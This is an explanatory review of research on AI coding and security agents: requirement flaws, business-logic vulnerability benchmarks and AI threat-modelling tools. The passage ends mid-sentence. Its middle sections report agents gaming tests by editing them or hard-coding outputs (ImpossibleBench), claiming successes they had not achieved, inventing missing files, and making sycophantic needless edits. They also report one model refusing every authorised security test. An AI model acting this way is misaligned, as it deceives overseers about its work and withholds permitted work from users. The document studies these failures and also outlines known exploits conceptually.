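GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one case in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek in 105. These figures don't measure how often finished code breaks a requirement, because the agents reported the cases before writing any code and sometimes hadn't yet decided. The models were also prompted specifically for such cases, which may have encouraged them to produce some.

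Asking an agent to review its own work helped little, presumably because it still relied on the premise that had caused its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 44.3% of the tasks unaided and at most 46.2% with any of three existing self-correction methods. Instead of asking for mistakes, Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, gives the agent an advisory role. A message presented as coming from the project's maintainers asks it where the task description would need to change. The next message drops this pretence and tells the agent to check each reported choice against the original description. The success rate rose to 50.2%. In a separate run without the advisory role, it was 43.4%, the same as in the unaided agent's first run.

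As one would expect, the gain was larger on the 61 tasks where GPT-5.6 Luna had something to reconsider. Success on those tasks was 8.6 points higher than the unaided agent's average, compared with 1.4 points on the rest. Other prompts have had less effect. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a prompt to think about how to interpret the task before editing changed Claude's success rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

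Tests that an agent writes for itself often repeat its misreading of the task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes a task in which users report that a network connection stays open after a response ends. The underlying rule also covers responses that fail or that the caller abandons halfway. In 11% of the failures examined, the agent fixed only the case it was shown and then tested only that case. In *FeatureArc* (2026), work that passed the agent's own final tests passed 52.9% of hidden tests, hardly more than the 47.9% for work that failed the agent's tests.

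These errors accumulate when each request builds on the last. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of those in chains of 20. The agents stopped when their own tests passed, and reviewing the code didn't reveal to them the mistakes those tests had missed.

### When the requirement itself is defective

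All of this evidence rests on the assumption that the requirement is right. When a written rule is wrong, agents can follow it too closely. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects in which a written coding standard contradicted working code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it prescribed the worse code. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally favor the code in front of them.

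*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. An automatically generated test typed a value into a web page before the page was ready to receive it, so the input was lost. Real users did not do this, but the agent bypassed the page's normal input handling to pass the test, and so met a specification that was wrong.

Agents also tend to act on false reports. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed. The models made unnecessary code changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then tended to do nothing when a bug was only partly fixed. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80% of users' mistaken complaints. This fell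 to 23 to 50% when the agents recorded their own claims about the work before replying.

An agent can test a bug report by running the program, but a false premise in the task description is harder to expose because it can affect both the program and its checks. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines systems that generate 64 candidate programs and use a verifier to select the best. False premises made the candidates worse. They also led the verifier to produce substantially fewer tests that could expose a bad candidate, while irrelevant additions to the task did not. As a result, even after selection, the programs were worse than those for the sound tasks. As in N-version programming, the generator and the verifier inherit the same error from the text they share.

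Models may notice more flaws in a requirement when asked to look for them. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that most models relied heavily on an explicit instruction to look for errors in the premises. Current models seem able to find contradictions when that is their whole task. In *Can You Check That?* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered all 500 items in a test for conflicts between network policies.

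Agents that have to deliver a program often behave differently. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a tool unrelated to the similarly named benchmark, describes earlier experiments called ImpossibleBench, in which researchers altered tests to contradict the task description. Agents commonly edited the tests or wrote the expected outputs directly into the program instead of reporting the contradiction. The SpecGuard tool therefore looks for such conflicts before any agent starts work, and aims to produce evidence that people can check without trusting the model's verdict.

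Some agents do report problems, or could ask the user about them if the system allowed it. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld a fact needed for an edit, some models reported in every trial that they could not proceed. Others never did and instead invented the missing file or guessed the value.

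## Can AI security agents find violations of rules that nobody wrote down?

A program that writes outside its own memory is faulty whatever its purpose, so a checker can recognise the fault without knowing any of the program's requirements. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for concentrating on memory errors when they tested the Anthropic model. If a model reports a memory error, researchers can check it by running the example in the report with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

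A business-logic vulnerability, a security hole that breaks a rule particular to one application, sets off no such alarm. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Graylog, a program for managing computer logs. An ordinary Graylog user may create an access token, which lets other software act in that user's name. In some versions, an ordinary user could also create a token for an administrator and gain the administrator's powers. The code checked that the user had permission to create tokens, but not that the token was for that user. Graylog responded as it would to a legitimate request. To notice the fault, a checker has to compare the user making the request with the token's owner and know that, for ordinary users, the two must be the same person. If nobody has written that rule down, the checker has to infer it from the code, from similar software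 or from general knowledge of such systems.

### The tools before language models

Older tools mostly couldn't infer such rules. In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They collected 341 serious bugs found in paid auditing contests and 44 from real attacks and bug-bounty reports, all from 2021 and 2022. They counted a bug as detectable if it belonged to a type that any of 37 published tools could detect, which assumes that every tool works perfectly. Even so, 79.5% of the bugs in each group (271 and 35) were undetectable by any of the tools.

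Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of application-specific properties to check. Nearly all the tools relied on simple properties that apply to any contract, or on properties written by hand for one project. One tool, Vultron, had a broader rule that the total of everyone's balances in an asset should stay constant, but a lending contract can change that total in normal use.

The 80% is a share of the bugs left when the auditors and attackers arrived. Developers may already have run the tools and fixed the bugs they found, in which case the tools had caught a larger share of the original bugs.

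### AnonVul

Language models can try to infer unwritten rules, but they are hard to test fairly because their training data may already describe the flaws they are asked to find. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 business-logic vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. They renamed each application (Graylog became "operations-console") and replaced version numbers, web addresses and other identifying details, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows.

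An agent receives a login, a description of what its user may do, and a general instruction to look for logic vulnerabilities. A hidden monitor records a success only if the agent causes the specific forbidden effect. Before including a case, the researchers confirmed that a known attack triggered the monitor on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one.

Each of six agent systems attempted every case twice, once with only the running application and once with its source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The last column gives the share of each system's failures that the researchers attributed to not inferring the relevant rule. All figures are percentages.

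| Model | Found, application only | Found, with source code | Found overall | Failures to infer the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 23.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 28.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 23.4 |

Together, the six systems found 63 of the vulnerabilities at least once and never found the other 69. These rates count only whether an agent found one chosen flaw per application, so it got no credit for finding others. In one attempt on Gitea, a code-hosting service, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but failed because none was the chosen flaw.

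### Why the agents failed

Yang and colleagues went through all 1,353 failed attempts and gave each a main cause:

- In 34.6%, the agent did not work out who should be denied which operation, on what and in which circumstances.
- In 24.2%, it lost control of the test, for example by repeating a fruitless search or deleting something the test needed.
- In 22.2%, it pursued the wrong kind of problem.
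- In 14.4%, it misjudged its own results, usually by claiming a success that it hadn't achieved.
- In 4.5%, it overlooked or failed to use evidence that it had already seen.

The Gitea flaw let a collaborator with read-only access obtain an unpublished release. The attack is technically simple, since it takes a single request, but an agent has to realise that the release is a draft and that this collaborator shouldn't be able to get it. Opus 4.8 did so from the running application alone, while GPT-5.4 needed the source code as well.

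Opus 4.8 had the best overall score and also the highest share of failures that came from not inferring the rule. It seldom lost control of a test, so when it failed, the cause was usually the inference. Kimi K2.6 lost control of the test in over half of its failures. If better models mainly improve at running tests, not inferring the rule will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

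The categories overlap, though. On Moodle, a teaching platform, GPT-5.4 looked for exposed installation files and never tested whether a coordinator could read data about another group of students. The researchers classified this as pursuing the wrong kind of problem, but the agent might have done so because it hadn't inferred that coordinators shouldn't see other groups' data. Together the two categories cover 57% of the failures, so the true share caused by missing a rule could be well above 34.6%.

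Agents did best at finding flaws in permissions, which work similarly in many applications. They found none of the vulnerabilities that depended on interpreting the meaning or context of data.

### What the software's name adds

The researchers restored the original names and version numbers for 20 of the cases, chosen to balance earlier successes and failures. Discovery rose from 21.25% to 40.83% of 240 attempts. On Copyparty, a file server, the agents succeeded in two of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it.

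Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that the agents rely heavily on identity cues. In about a quarter of the named attempts, the agents did refer to past vulnerabilities or suspected weaknesses of the product. Such memories could also mislead them, as when Kimi K2.6 spent its attempt on the named version of Gitea pursuing old, unrelated flaws. When the names were restored, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure.

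But a name can also give a model legitimate information that an anonymous application lacks. Someone who knows what Gitea is for also knows roughly what a read-only collaborator should be able to do. With names restored, the researchers attributed only 4.9% of the failures to not inferring the rule, down from 34.6%. The 4.9% is probably too low, because they attributed a failure to loss of control by default when its records were thin. The 20 cases also weren't a random sample. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that names helped agents infer the rules as well as reminding them of known bugs.

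The higher rate is more realistic for a security team checking a famous open-source product. A company checking its own in-house software is closer to the anonymous condition, because no model will have read about that software. But the company could give the agent its manuals and policies, and AnonVul did not test the effect of doing so.

### More time and newer models

To find out whether the limits had held the agents back, Yang and colleagues retested ten vulnerabilities that all six systems had missed, allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt and adding two newer models. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, and seven of the ten vulnerabilities were still not found. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in four of its 20 attempts, Opus 4.8 in three and GPT-5.4 in one. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 on policy grounds, so its ability is unknown.

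Five of the eight successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so a second try seems to have mattered at least as much as the larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20% can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 23.1% on the whole benchmark, because these ten cases were selected for their difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score considerably higher on all 132 cases. Newer models have therefore already overtaken those in the main results, though this small trial doesn't show by how much.

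### Learning rules from similar software

A checker can look up how other programs handle the same situation instead of relying on what a model happens to know. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for smart contracts. Its motivating example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. Borrowers on such a service must keep enough collateral to cover their debts. One of Euler's functions let users donate tokens to its reserves. It checked that the user had the tokens, but not that the remaining collateral would still cover the user's debts. An attacker deliberately made an account insolvent this way and profited from the forced sale of its collateral. Another lending contract Gao and colleagues examined makes this check when a user withdraws collateral. Donating has a different purpose, but it also reduces the collateral, so the same rule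 should apply.

LogicScan works in five steps:

1. It selects 43,749 long-established and busy contracts from 817,772 on the Ethereum blockchain.
2. A small language model describes what each public function does and lists the conditions that it checks before acting. A program confirms that the number of conditions matches the code.
3. For a function under audit, LogicScan retrieves up to five functions with similar descriptions from contracts of the same type.
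4. It keeps the conditions that at least half of the retrieved functions check, which means three if there are five.
5. A larger model looks for these conditions in the audited function and reports any that are missing.

On Web3Bugs, a collection of flaws from professional audits, LogicScan found 111 of 134 vulnerable functions (82.8%) with 56 false alarms, while GPT-5.2 without the mined rules found 52 with 231 false alarms. On DeFiHacks, which records real attacks, LogicScan found 66 of 70 (94.3%) with 19 false alarms, while GPT-5.2 found 43 with 192 false alarms. The comparison is good evidence that the mined rules help. The attacks are public, so a model might have memorized some of them, but that also applies to GPT-5.2, which did much worse.

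Treating common practice as the specification causes false alarms when developers make unusual but legitimate design choices. Such choices accounted for 38 of LogicScan's 75 false alarms. For example, most contracts for non-fungible tokens, which represent unique items, forbid owners from naming themselves as the person authorised to manage their tokens. LogicScan flagged one contract for lacking this prohibition, although the contract complied with the published standard and the omission created no security hole. Gao and colleagues note that a widely used reference implementation has itself changed in this respect, so the majority was partly following an older convention. They still regard such reports as useful prompts for an auditor, which is reasonable if someone has time to read them.

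In another 13 false alarms, the seemingly missing check was elsewhere in the project, and in seven the programming language enforced it. Better analysis of the code could remove these 20, because the necessary facts are in the code. For the 38 unusual designs, a checker would need information about what the developers intended.

The opposite error is more serious, since a practice can be common and wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a simplified version of an attack on Deus Finance, a lending contract that lost $3.1 million. The contract calculated the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, from an exchange's pool by dividing the dollars in the pool by the ether in it. Suppose that the pool holds 100 ether and $400,000, so the price is $4,000. Bob has deposited 100 ether and borrowed $100,000. Anyone may pay off his loan and take his ether if

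0.8 × price × 100 < 100,000

At $4,000 the left side is 320,000, so Bob is safe. The exchange keeps the product of its two holdings constant. If Alice sells it 100 ether, it then holds 200 ether and $200,000, because 200 × 200,000 = 100 × 400,000. The calculated price falls to $1,000 and the left side to 80,000. Alice pays Bob's $100,000 debt, takes his ether, which is worth $400,000 on the wider market, and then reverses her first trade. She makes $300,000, and nobody else can intervene because it all happens in a single transaction.

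The contract calculated the price as its developers intended, but they had made a false domain assumption, that the ratio in the pool always matches the market price. Zhang and colleagues call this shortcut a common faulty pattern. If most of the contracts that LogicScan retrieved used it, the vote would not reveal the flaw, just as 27 programs written from one faulty specification can produce the same wrong answer. Choosing old and busy contracts should help, because attackers have had longer to expose their mistakes, but most of those contracts could still be wrong.

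LogicScan also has nothing to compare a truly new function with, and it discards retrieved functions that aren't similar enough. Because it examines one function call at a time, it doesn't detect small rounding errors that an attacker can accumulate over many operations, as happened at the exchange Balancer.

### Learning rules from the project's own code

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules inside the project being checked. It uses an idea from Engler and colleagues (2001), who inferred programming rules from what most of the code does and treated exceptions as possible bugs. Its example comes from libvirt, software for managing virtual machines, which allows read-only connections whose users aren't supposed to change anything. A function for setting a timeout looked fine on its own, but it lacked the check that comparable functions used to reject these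 users.

Antaeus first ranks a project's functions by how likely they are to matter for security. It then gives a language model each selected function with the surrounding code and a summary of the whole project, including its users, what needs protection and how outsiders can reach it. The model lists each sensitive operation in the function, the conditions that would make it safe, and which of those conditions the code fails to meet.

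A final step removes concerns that come up throughout the project. For an operation with an unmet condition c, Antaeus finds the similar operations elsewhere in the project and calculates

coverage(c) = similar operations with the same unmet condition / all similar operations

If coverage is high and there are enough similar operations to judge by, Antaeus treats the omission as a project norm and drops the report.

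Armillotta and colleagues tested Antaeus on 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known flaw in access control or the protection of information. With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of the flaws in at least one of three runs. The best alternative, the same model exploring freely with Antaeus's ranking of functions, found 13. Without the project summary, Antaeus found 11 and missed the libvirt flaw. Switching Antaeus to the newer Opus 4.8 did not change the total of 20. The evidence about the project's rules therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between these two models.

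Antaeus's main weakness is its false alarms, which averaged 1,732 per run across the 35 projects, or 87 for every flaw found. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 289 hours, or more than 14 hours per flaw. Opus 4.8 exploring by itself, without the ranking, found only seven flaws but raised fewer false alarms, with 240 in total, or 34 per flaw. Some of the alarms may be real, since nobody has shown that these projects contain no other flaws. Even so, Antaeus's higher number of false alarms per flaw is a problem if reviewers' time is scarce.

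Dropping project-wide concerns removed a quarter of the false alarms and none of the known flaws. But this step assumes that the project is mostly right, so it can miss a wrong rule that the developers follow consistently. If every function in libvirt had lacked the read-only check, for example, the same concern would have appeared everywhere and Antaeus might have discarded it as normal.

Some rules are easier to recover because they are partly written down. *AgenTest* (2026) tests customer-service agents for airlines, shops and telephone companies, and draws its rules from the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools and general knowledge of the business. It produced 551 rules and found violations of 89 with one underlying model and 121 with another. In about 60% of the runs that broke a rule, the final state alone did not reveal the violation. For example, an agent that issues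 a refund before confirming a customer's identity could leave the same account balance as one that confirms it first.

### Broken rules and wrong rules

In most of the flaws in these studies, code breaks an unwritten rule that its developers would readily accept. Graylog's developers fixed the code so that users could no longer create tokens for an administrator, and did not have to reconsider who should have tokens. As in the Warsaw case, the classification depends on the standard used, and this is an implementation flaw only if the unwritten rule counts as part of the specification. Euler is harder to classify because its designers may never have considered whether the rule about collateral applied to donations.

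Deus is a clear case of a specification flaw, but benchmarks built from repaired software will contain few like it. AnonVul includes a vulnerability only if the project has published enough to establish both the faulty and the correct behaviour, and developers who still accept a wrong rule have no reason to publish a repair. The 23.1% and the 20 of 35 therefore mainly measure how well agents find departures from rules that developers accept. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would question the rule itself. People can also question a rule earlier, by analysing the design before any code exists.

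The older smart-contract study gives a rough idea of how common wrong assumptions are. Two of its seven categories of bugs that tools cannot find involve false beliefs about a contract's surroundings. One is price manipulation, as at Deus. The other covers bugs that arose because developers thought the blockchain would stop other users from interfering with a series of transactions, when it protects only individual transactions. Together, the two categories account for 14% of the contest bugs (38 of 271), but 40% of the bugs from attacks and bounty reports (14 of 35).

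The second group is small, and attackers choose the bugs that pay best, so the difference may not be due to auditing alone. But it fits what Zhang and colleagues found about which bugs are hard to detect. Three quarters of the price-manipulation bugs in the contests were each reported by only one auditor, the highest share for any category, so human experts missed these flaws most often.

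## Can AI threat-modelling tools find wrong design assumptions?

Threat modelling means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it, usually before programmers have written any code. Many of the threats analysts list at this stage are mistakes that a programmer might make later, such as failing to check a customer's input. A tool can be good at predicting those mistakes without testing the design's assumptions, even though this looks like the best time to catch a wrong one, since there is no code yet to distract from the design.

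### A small system

OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a documentation page for the company's code-security agent, describes a small system that can serve as an example. Customers use a public web service to change their accounts. This service relies on one internal service to check identities and sends billing changes to another. Suppose the billing service keeps its records in a database.

An analyst starts by drawing a data-flow diagram. *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now* (Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka, 2024) explains that these diagrams have four kinds of element: external entities (here the customer), processes (the three services), data stores (the database) and data flows (the four arrows). The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The designer of this system draws only one, between the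 customers and the public service, because everything behind it belongs to the company.

The analyst then goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Category | What an attacker does | Example in this system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates a user or device | Logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Alters or destroys data | Changes a balance in the database |
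| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can trace | Changes an account, then denies it when there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Sees another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Makes a service unavailable | Floods the public service with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers beyond those intended | Acquires an administrator's rights |

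Finally, the analyst lists the threats that seem feasible and decides what the system must do about each one, such as logging account changes. These decisions become security requirements.

The dangerous assumption enters with the trust boundary. In the symbols of Zave and Jackson's formula:

- R: only the owner of an account can change its billing details.
- S: the billing service carries out every change request that arrives over the internal network.
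- W: only the public service sends such requests, and only after confirming that the customer owns the account.

R follows from W and S. But suppose the company also runs an old reporting program on the same network, and an attacker takes control of it. The attacker can send the billing service requests to change anyone's details, and the service will carry them out, as S requires.

An analyst who considered spoofing on the arrow into the billing service might notice this, but a conventional tool is less likely to. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and the open-source OWASP Threat Dragon apply a library of rules to the diagram. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Threat Dragon chooses its suggestions by element type and by which flows cross a trust boundary. A designer who trusts the internal network draws no boundary there, so the tool works from a diagram that already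 contains that assumption.

A tool could check the assumption if it had a list of everything running on the network. Without one, it could still work out what would happen if an attacker took over each trusted component in turn. It could also ask the people who run the network what else is on it.

### ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's tool

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for AI in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They compared Microsoft's tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which gives a language model (GPT-5 in this experiment) a system's design documents and catalogues of known threats. They ran both on AzureGoat, a cloud application, and VulnBank, a banking application. Both applications have deliberate security holes so that people can practise finding them.

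Neither tool received the code or the list of vulnerabilities. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered by a tool if at least one threat that tool reported described the vulnerability or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Tool and input | AzureGoat (7 known) | VulnBank (63 known) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | – | 54 |
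| ThreMoLIA, more extra documentation | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | – | 58 |

ThreMoLIA's best total is therefore 65 of 70 (93%), against 39 of 70 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. The 65 combines two sets of results. Six of the VulnBank vulnerabilities appeared only in the set with less documentation and four only in the set with more, so part of the gain probably came from having a second attempt. Without the extra documentation, which is the closest match to what Microsoft's tool received, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of 70 (76%), still clearly ahead of Microsoft's tool.

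VulnBank also has an AI customer-support feature with ten vulnerabilities. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, presumably because its rules barely cover language models, while the merged ThreMoLIA result included them all. Of the other 60 vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA found 55 and Microsoft's tool found 39.

A bigger problem is that the score ignores false alarms. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching vulnerability can still be valid, since a system might face any number of threats. That is a fair point about threat modelling, but it lets a tool raise its score just by listing more threats. The billing example has nine items in its diagram, so a program that attached all six STRIDE categories to each would list 54 threats without analysing how billing works. A generous expert could credit that list with covering a great deal. The team had also built one of the two tools, and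 the paper doesn't mention hiding from the expert which tool produced each threat.

GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of both applications. The team renamed them to reduce this risk, which was sensible because the AnonVul agents did much better when they had an application's name. But GPT-5 could still have recognised the applications from the renamed diagrams.

ThreMoLIA covered all seven faults on AzureGoat's list. Whether this shows that it can find wrong design assumptions depends mostly on what kinds of fault they were.

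| Vulnerability | Nature of the fault | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Coding: the site runs a user's text as a script | Missed |
| NoSQL injection | Coding: the database treats a user's text as a command | Covered |
| Insecure direct object reference | A missing check on who may open a record | Missed |
| Server-side request forgery | Coding: a user can make the server send requests elsewhere | Missed |
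| Data exposure and password reset | Mixed | Covered |
| Storage misconfiguration | Wrong settings | Covered |
| Identity misconfiguration | Wrong settings | Covered |

Most of these break rules that nearly any developer would accept. Server-side request forgery comes closest to the problem in the billing example, because an attacker could use it to send requests from inside a trusted network. But a tool gets credit for naming this vulnerability, a standard entry in catalogues of web attacks, even if it never mentions that some internal service trusts the network too much. VulnBank's list is more varied and includes some business-logic weaknesses, but its developers also planted familiar types of flaw for people to practise on. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a tool predicts common mistakes.

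### Comparisons with human analysts

AI tools do much worse when people supply the reference answers. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six AI tools had produced for two systems with biometric authentication, which identifies people by physical features such as fingerprints. The study compared these with four baselines representing the work of novice and expert analysts, using a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially at finding expert-level threats.

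A plausible explanation is that experts add threats that depend on details of the particular system, whereas a planted vulnerability is usually of a common type. But this comparison has the opposite bias to ThreMoLIA's. A tool gets no credit for a valid threat that none of the human analysts listed, and automatic matching may fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same threat. Newer models would probably also do better. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the underlying model's reasoning ability affected performance about as much as how the tool prompted it.

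In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested a narrower skill. They gave eight small, openly available models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. In one threat, an attacker uses a fake version of the network component that manages phones' connections to obtain users' private information. A threat can belong to several categories, and this one plausibly involves both spoofing and information disclosure.

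The team tried 52 configurations, varying the model, the prompt and the amount of randomness in the output. Models with extra training on telecommunications or security did not consistently beat their general-purpose counterparts. Larger models usually did better, but not reliably enough for the task. Some answers used categories that don't exist in STRIDE or gave an explanation that contradicted the chosen label.

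Each configuration involved only 36 yes-or-no decisions (six categories for each of six threats), and small models are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do. Carleton University describes an earlier study of the same task that used larger commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest accuracy was 72%. More importantly, these studies gave the models the threats to sort, so they did not test whether a model would suggest on its own that a network component might be fake.

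Even a relevant threat may be too vague to expose an assumption. Jawad and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about reports that Microsoft's tool and Threat Dragon generated for a vaccination records system. Some of Threat Dragon's entries had descriptions such as "A generic tampering threat". The participants were dissatisfied with the quality of the suggestions and wanted details they could act on.

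Language models write more fluently, which can make a weak analysis harder to recognise. On the blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modelling, described one AI-written threat model as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". He thought it was bad, partly because it began with a list of assets and attackers rather than the four questions he recommends. This is one expert's opinion of one example. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose more general criteria in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. They suggest that a useful description should identify the design flaw, suggest a remedy, explain why the threat matters and fit the system in question. "An attacker could spoof an internal service" fails most of these criteria, whereas "The billing service accepts requests from any program on the internal network,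 including the old reporting program" identifies the fault in W.

### Threat models written from code

Some tools infer the design from the program's code instead of relying on the designer's diagram. ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, reads a code repository and records the services, data flows and login methods it finds. A language model then describes possible threats, including the attacker, what the attacker can do and the resulting harm for each. ThreatForest expands these into attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and proposes defences.

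One threat that ThreatForest wrote for a chatbot application does concern a design assumption. The application had a filter to remove personal information and stored its conversations in a database. ThreatForest warned that an insider with access to the database could read personal information that the filter had missed. The design is safe from this threat only if the filter catches everything or no insider misuses their access. A model can identify this threat without information about the company, because security writing often covers imperfect filters and dishonest insiders.

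Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three AI raters scored the results, and a fourth could confirm or lower the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, ThreatForest scored 0.63 for its threats and 0.68 for its proposed defences. Asking the same model to produce everything in a single call scored 0.71 for threats and 0.78 for defences, and cost an average of $1.33 per application instead of $7.78. ThreatForest produced more detail, with about 240 attack steps per application compared with 87 from the single call.

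These scores are weak evidence about missed threats, because the raters scored completeness without an independent list of real threats to compare with. ThreatForest also produced exactly 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a factory system, which suggests that the number depended more on the tool's instructions than on the dangers in each system.

Between stages, ordinary programs check that the output has all its required parts and refers only to components that exist. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that these programs can't detect a statement that is well formed but wrong. The researchers leave that to people, who can review the description of the system, answer an AI interviewer's questions and point out missing threats. In the billing example, the interview would be the best chance of discovering the old reporting program. However, the experiments didn't measure how much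 the human reviews improved the results.

OpenAI's code-security agent also starts from the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, which presented an early version, says that the agent reads the whole repository and writes a threat model "reflecting its understanding of the project's security objectives and design". The agent then uses this model to look for vulnerabilities. The current version is called Codex Security, and OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* adds that the threat model can record what the system trusts.

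A tool can record what a system trusts without finding out whether that trust is justified. In the billing example, the billing service's code doesn't check who sent a request. A programmer may have forgotten the check, or the company may deliberately trust its internal network. If the agent settles on the second explanation, it may write that trust into the threat model, and later scans will start from the wrong assumption.

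Some of the evidence against the assumption may also be outside the repository. The reporting program probably has its own repository, and the rules about which machines can connect to each other may be in another team's network device. An agent that reads files describing the deployment could find some of this evidence, but not a connection that somebody set up by hand.

OpenAI's documentation allows for such gaps by telling users that the agent's threat model is only a first draft, and the first thing to edit if the findings seem wrong. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a later guide, recommends updating the threat model as the architecture changes, and says users can supply architecture documents and security policies when they scan many repositories. These documents can help a great deal if they are right. The documentation's billing example includes an instruction to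 focus on "service-to-service trust boundaries", but a person who writes that instruction already suspects that the internal services may trust each other too much.

User edits can also add wrong assumptions to the threat model. When users change the severity of a finding, Codex Security can use their feedback to refine the model. Suppose it reports that the billing service doesn't check its callers, and the team marks the finding as unimportant because it wrongly believes only the company's own programs can reach the service. That mistake could then become part of the context for the next scan.

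The published results don't show how often the agent finds wrong assumptions. OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 30 days of scanning, but didn't sort them by cause. It also listed 15 high-impact vulnerabilities in open-source software as examples, of which seven are memory errors and most of the others are also familiar coding faults, such as a division by zero. One example may be a specification flaw. An application did not renew a user's login session after a password change, and its developers might never have considered that a user changing a password may want to shut out someone else who is already logged in.

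### People checking the threats

All these tools leave people to decide which threats are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an experiment to test how well people do this. Participants judge a list of threats, half real and half bogus, for two common software development tasks. Each participant has a data-flow diagram, access to a language model, both or neither. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the main experiment with practitioners, and it describes a preparatory trial with 41 master's students.

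One of the bogus threats shows how much such judgements depend on assumptions. In this threat, an attacker without an account or special rights could submit code to a project on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Mbaka and Tuma call this bogus because a project's owner can set rules that protect its code from unauthorised changes, but that reason holds only if the owner has set them. The threat is probably bogus anyway, since GitHub requires people to log in before they can submit code. Still, a participant who asked whether the protection was switched on would be questioning the kind of assumption that threat modelling should expose.

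*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a related experiment with 98 students in two countries. Participants who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, thought data-flow diagrams were useful. But the data-flow diagrams made no significant difference to how well they separated real threats from invented ones. Perhaps the sequence diagram already contained most of the information they needed. The experiment did not include AI advice, so it can't show whether a language model would help people notice a false assumption or persuade them to accept one.

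### Changing who is trusted

A more rigorous approach lets an analyst switch trust on and off. Fang, Liu and Xing (2026) do this in *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* with LL-Verifier, which examines the design of a protocol (the rules by which devices, apps and servers communicate). They applied it mainly to smart-home products, where a protocol determines who owns a device and who else may control it.

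LL-Verifier works in four steps:

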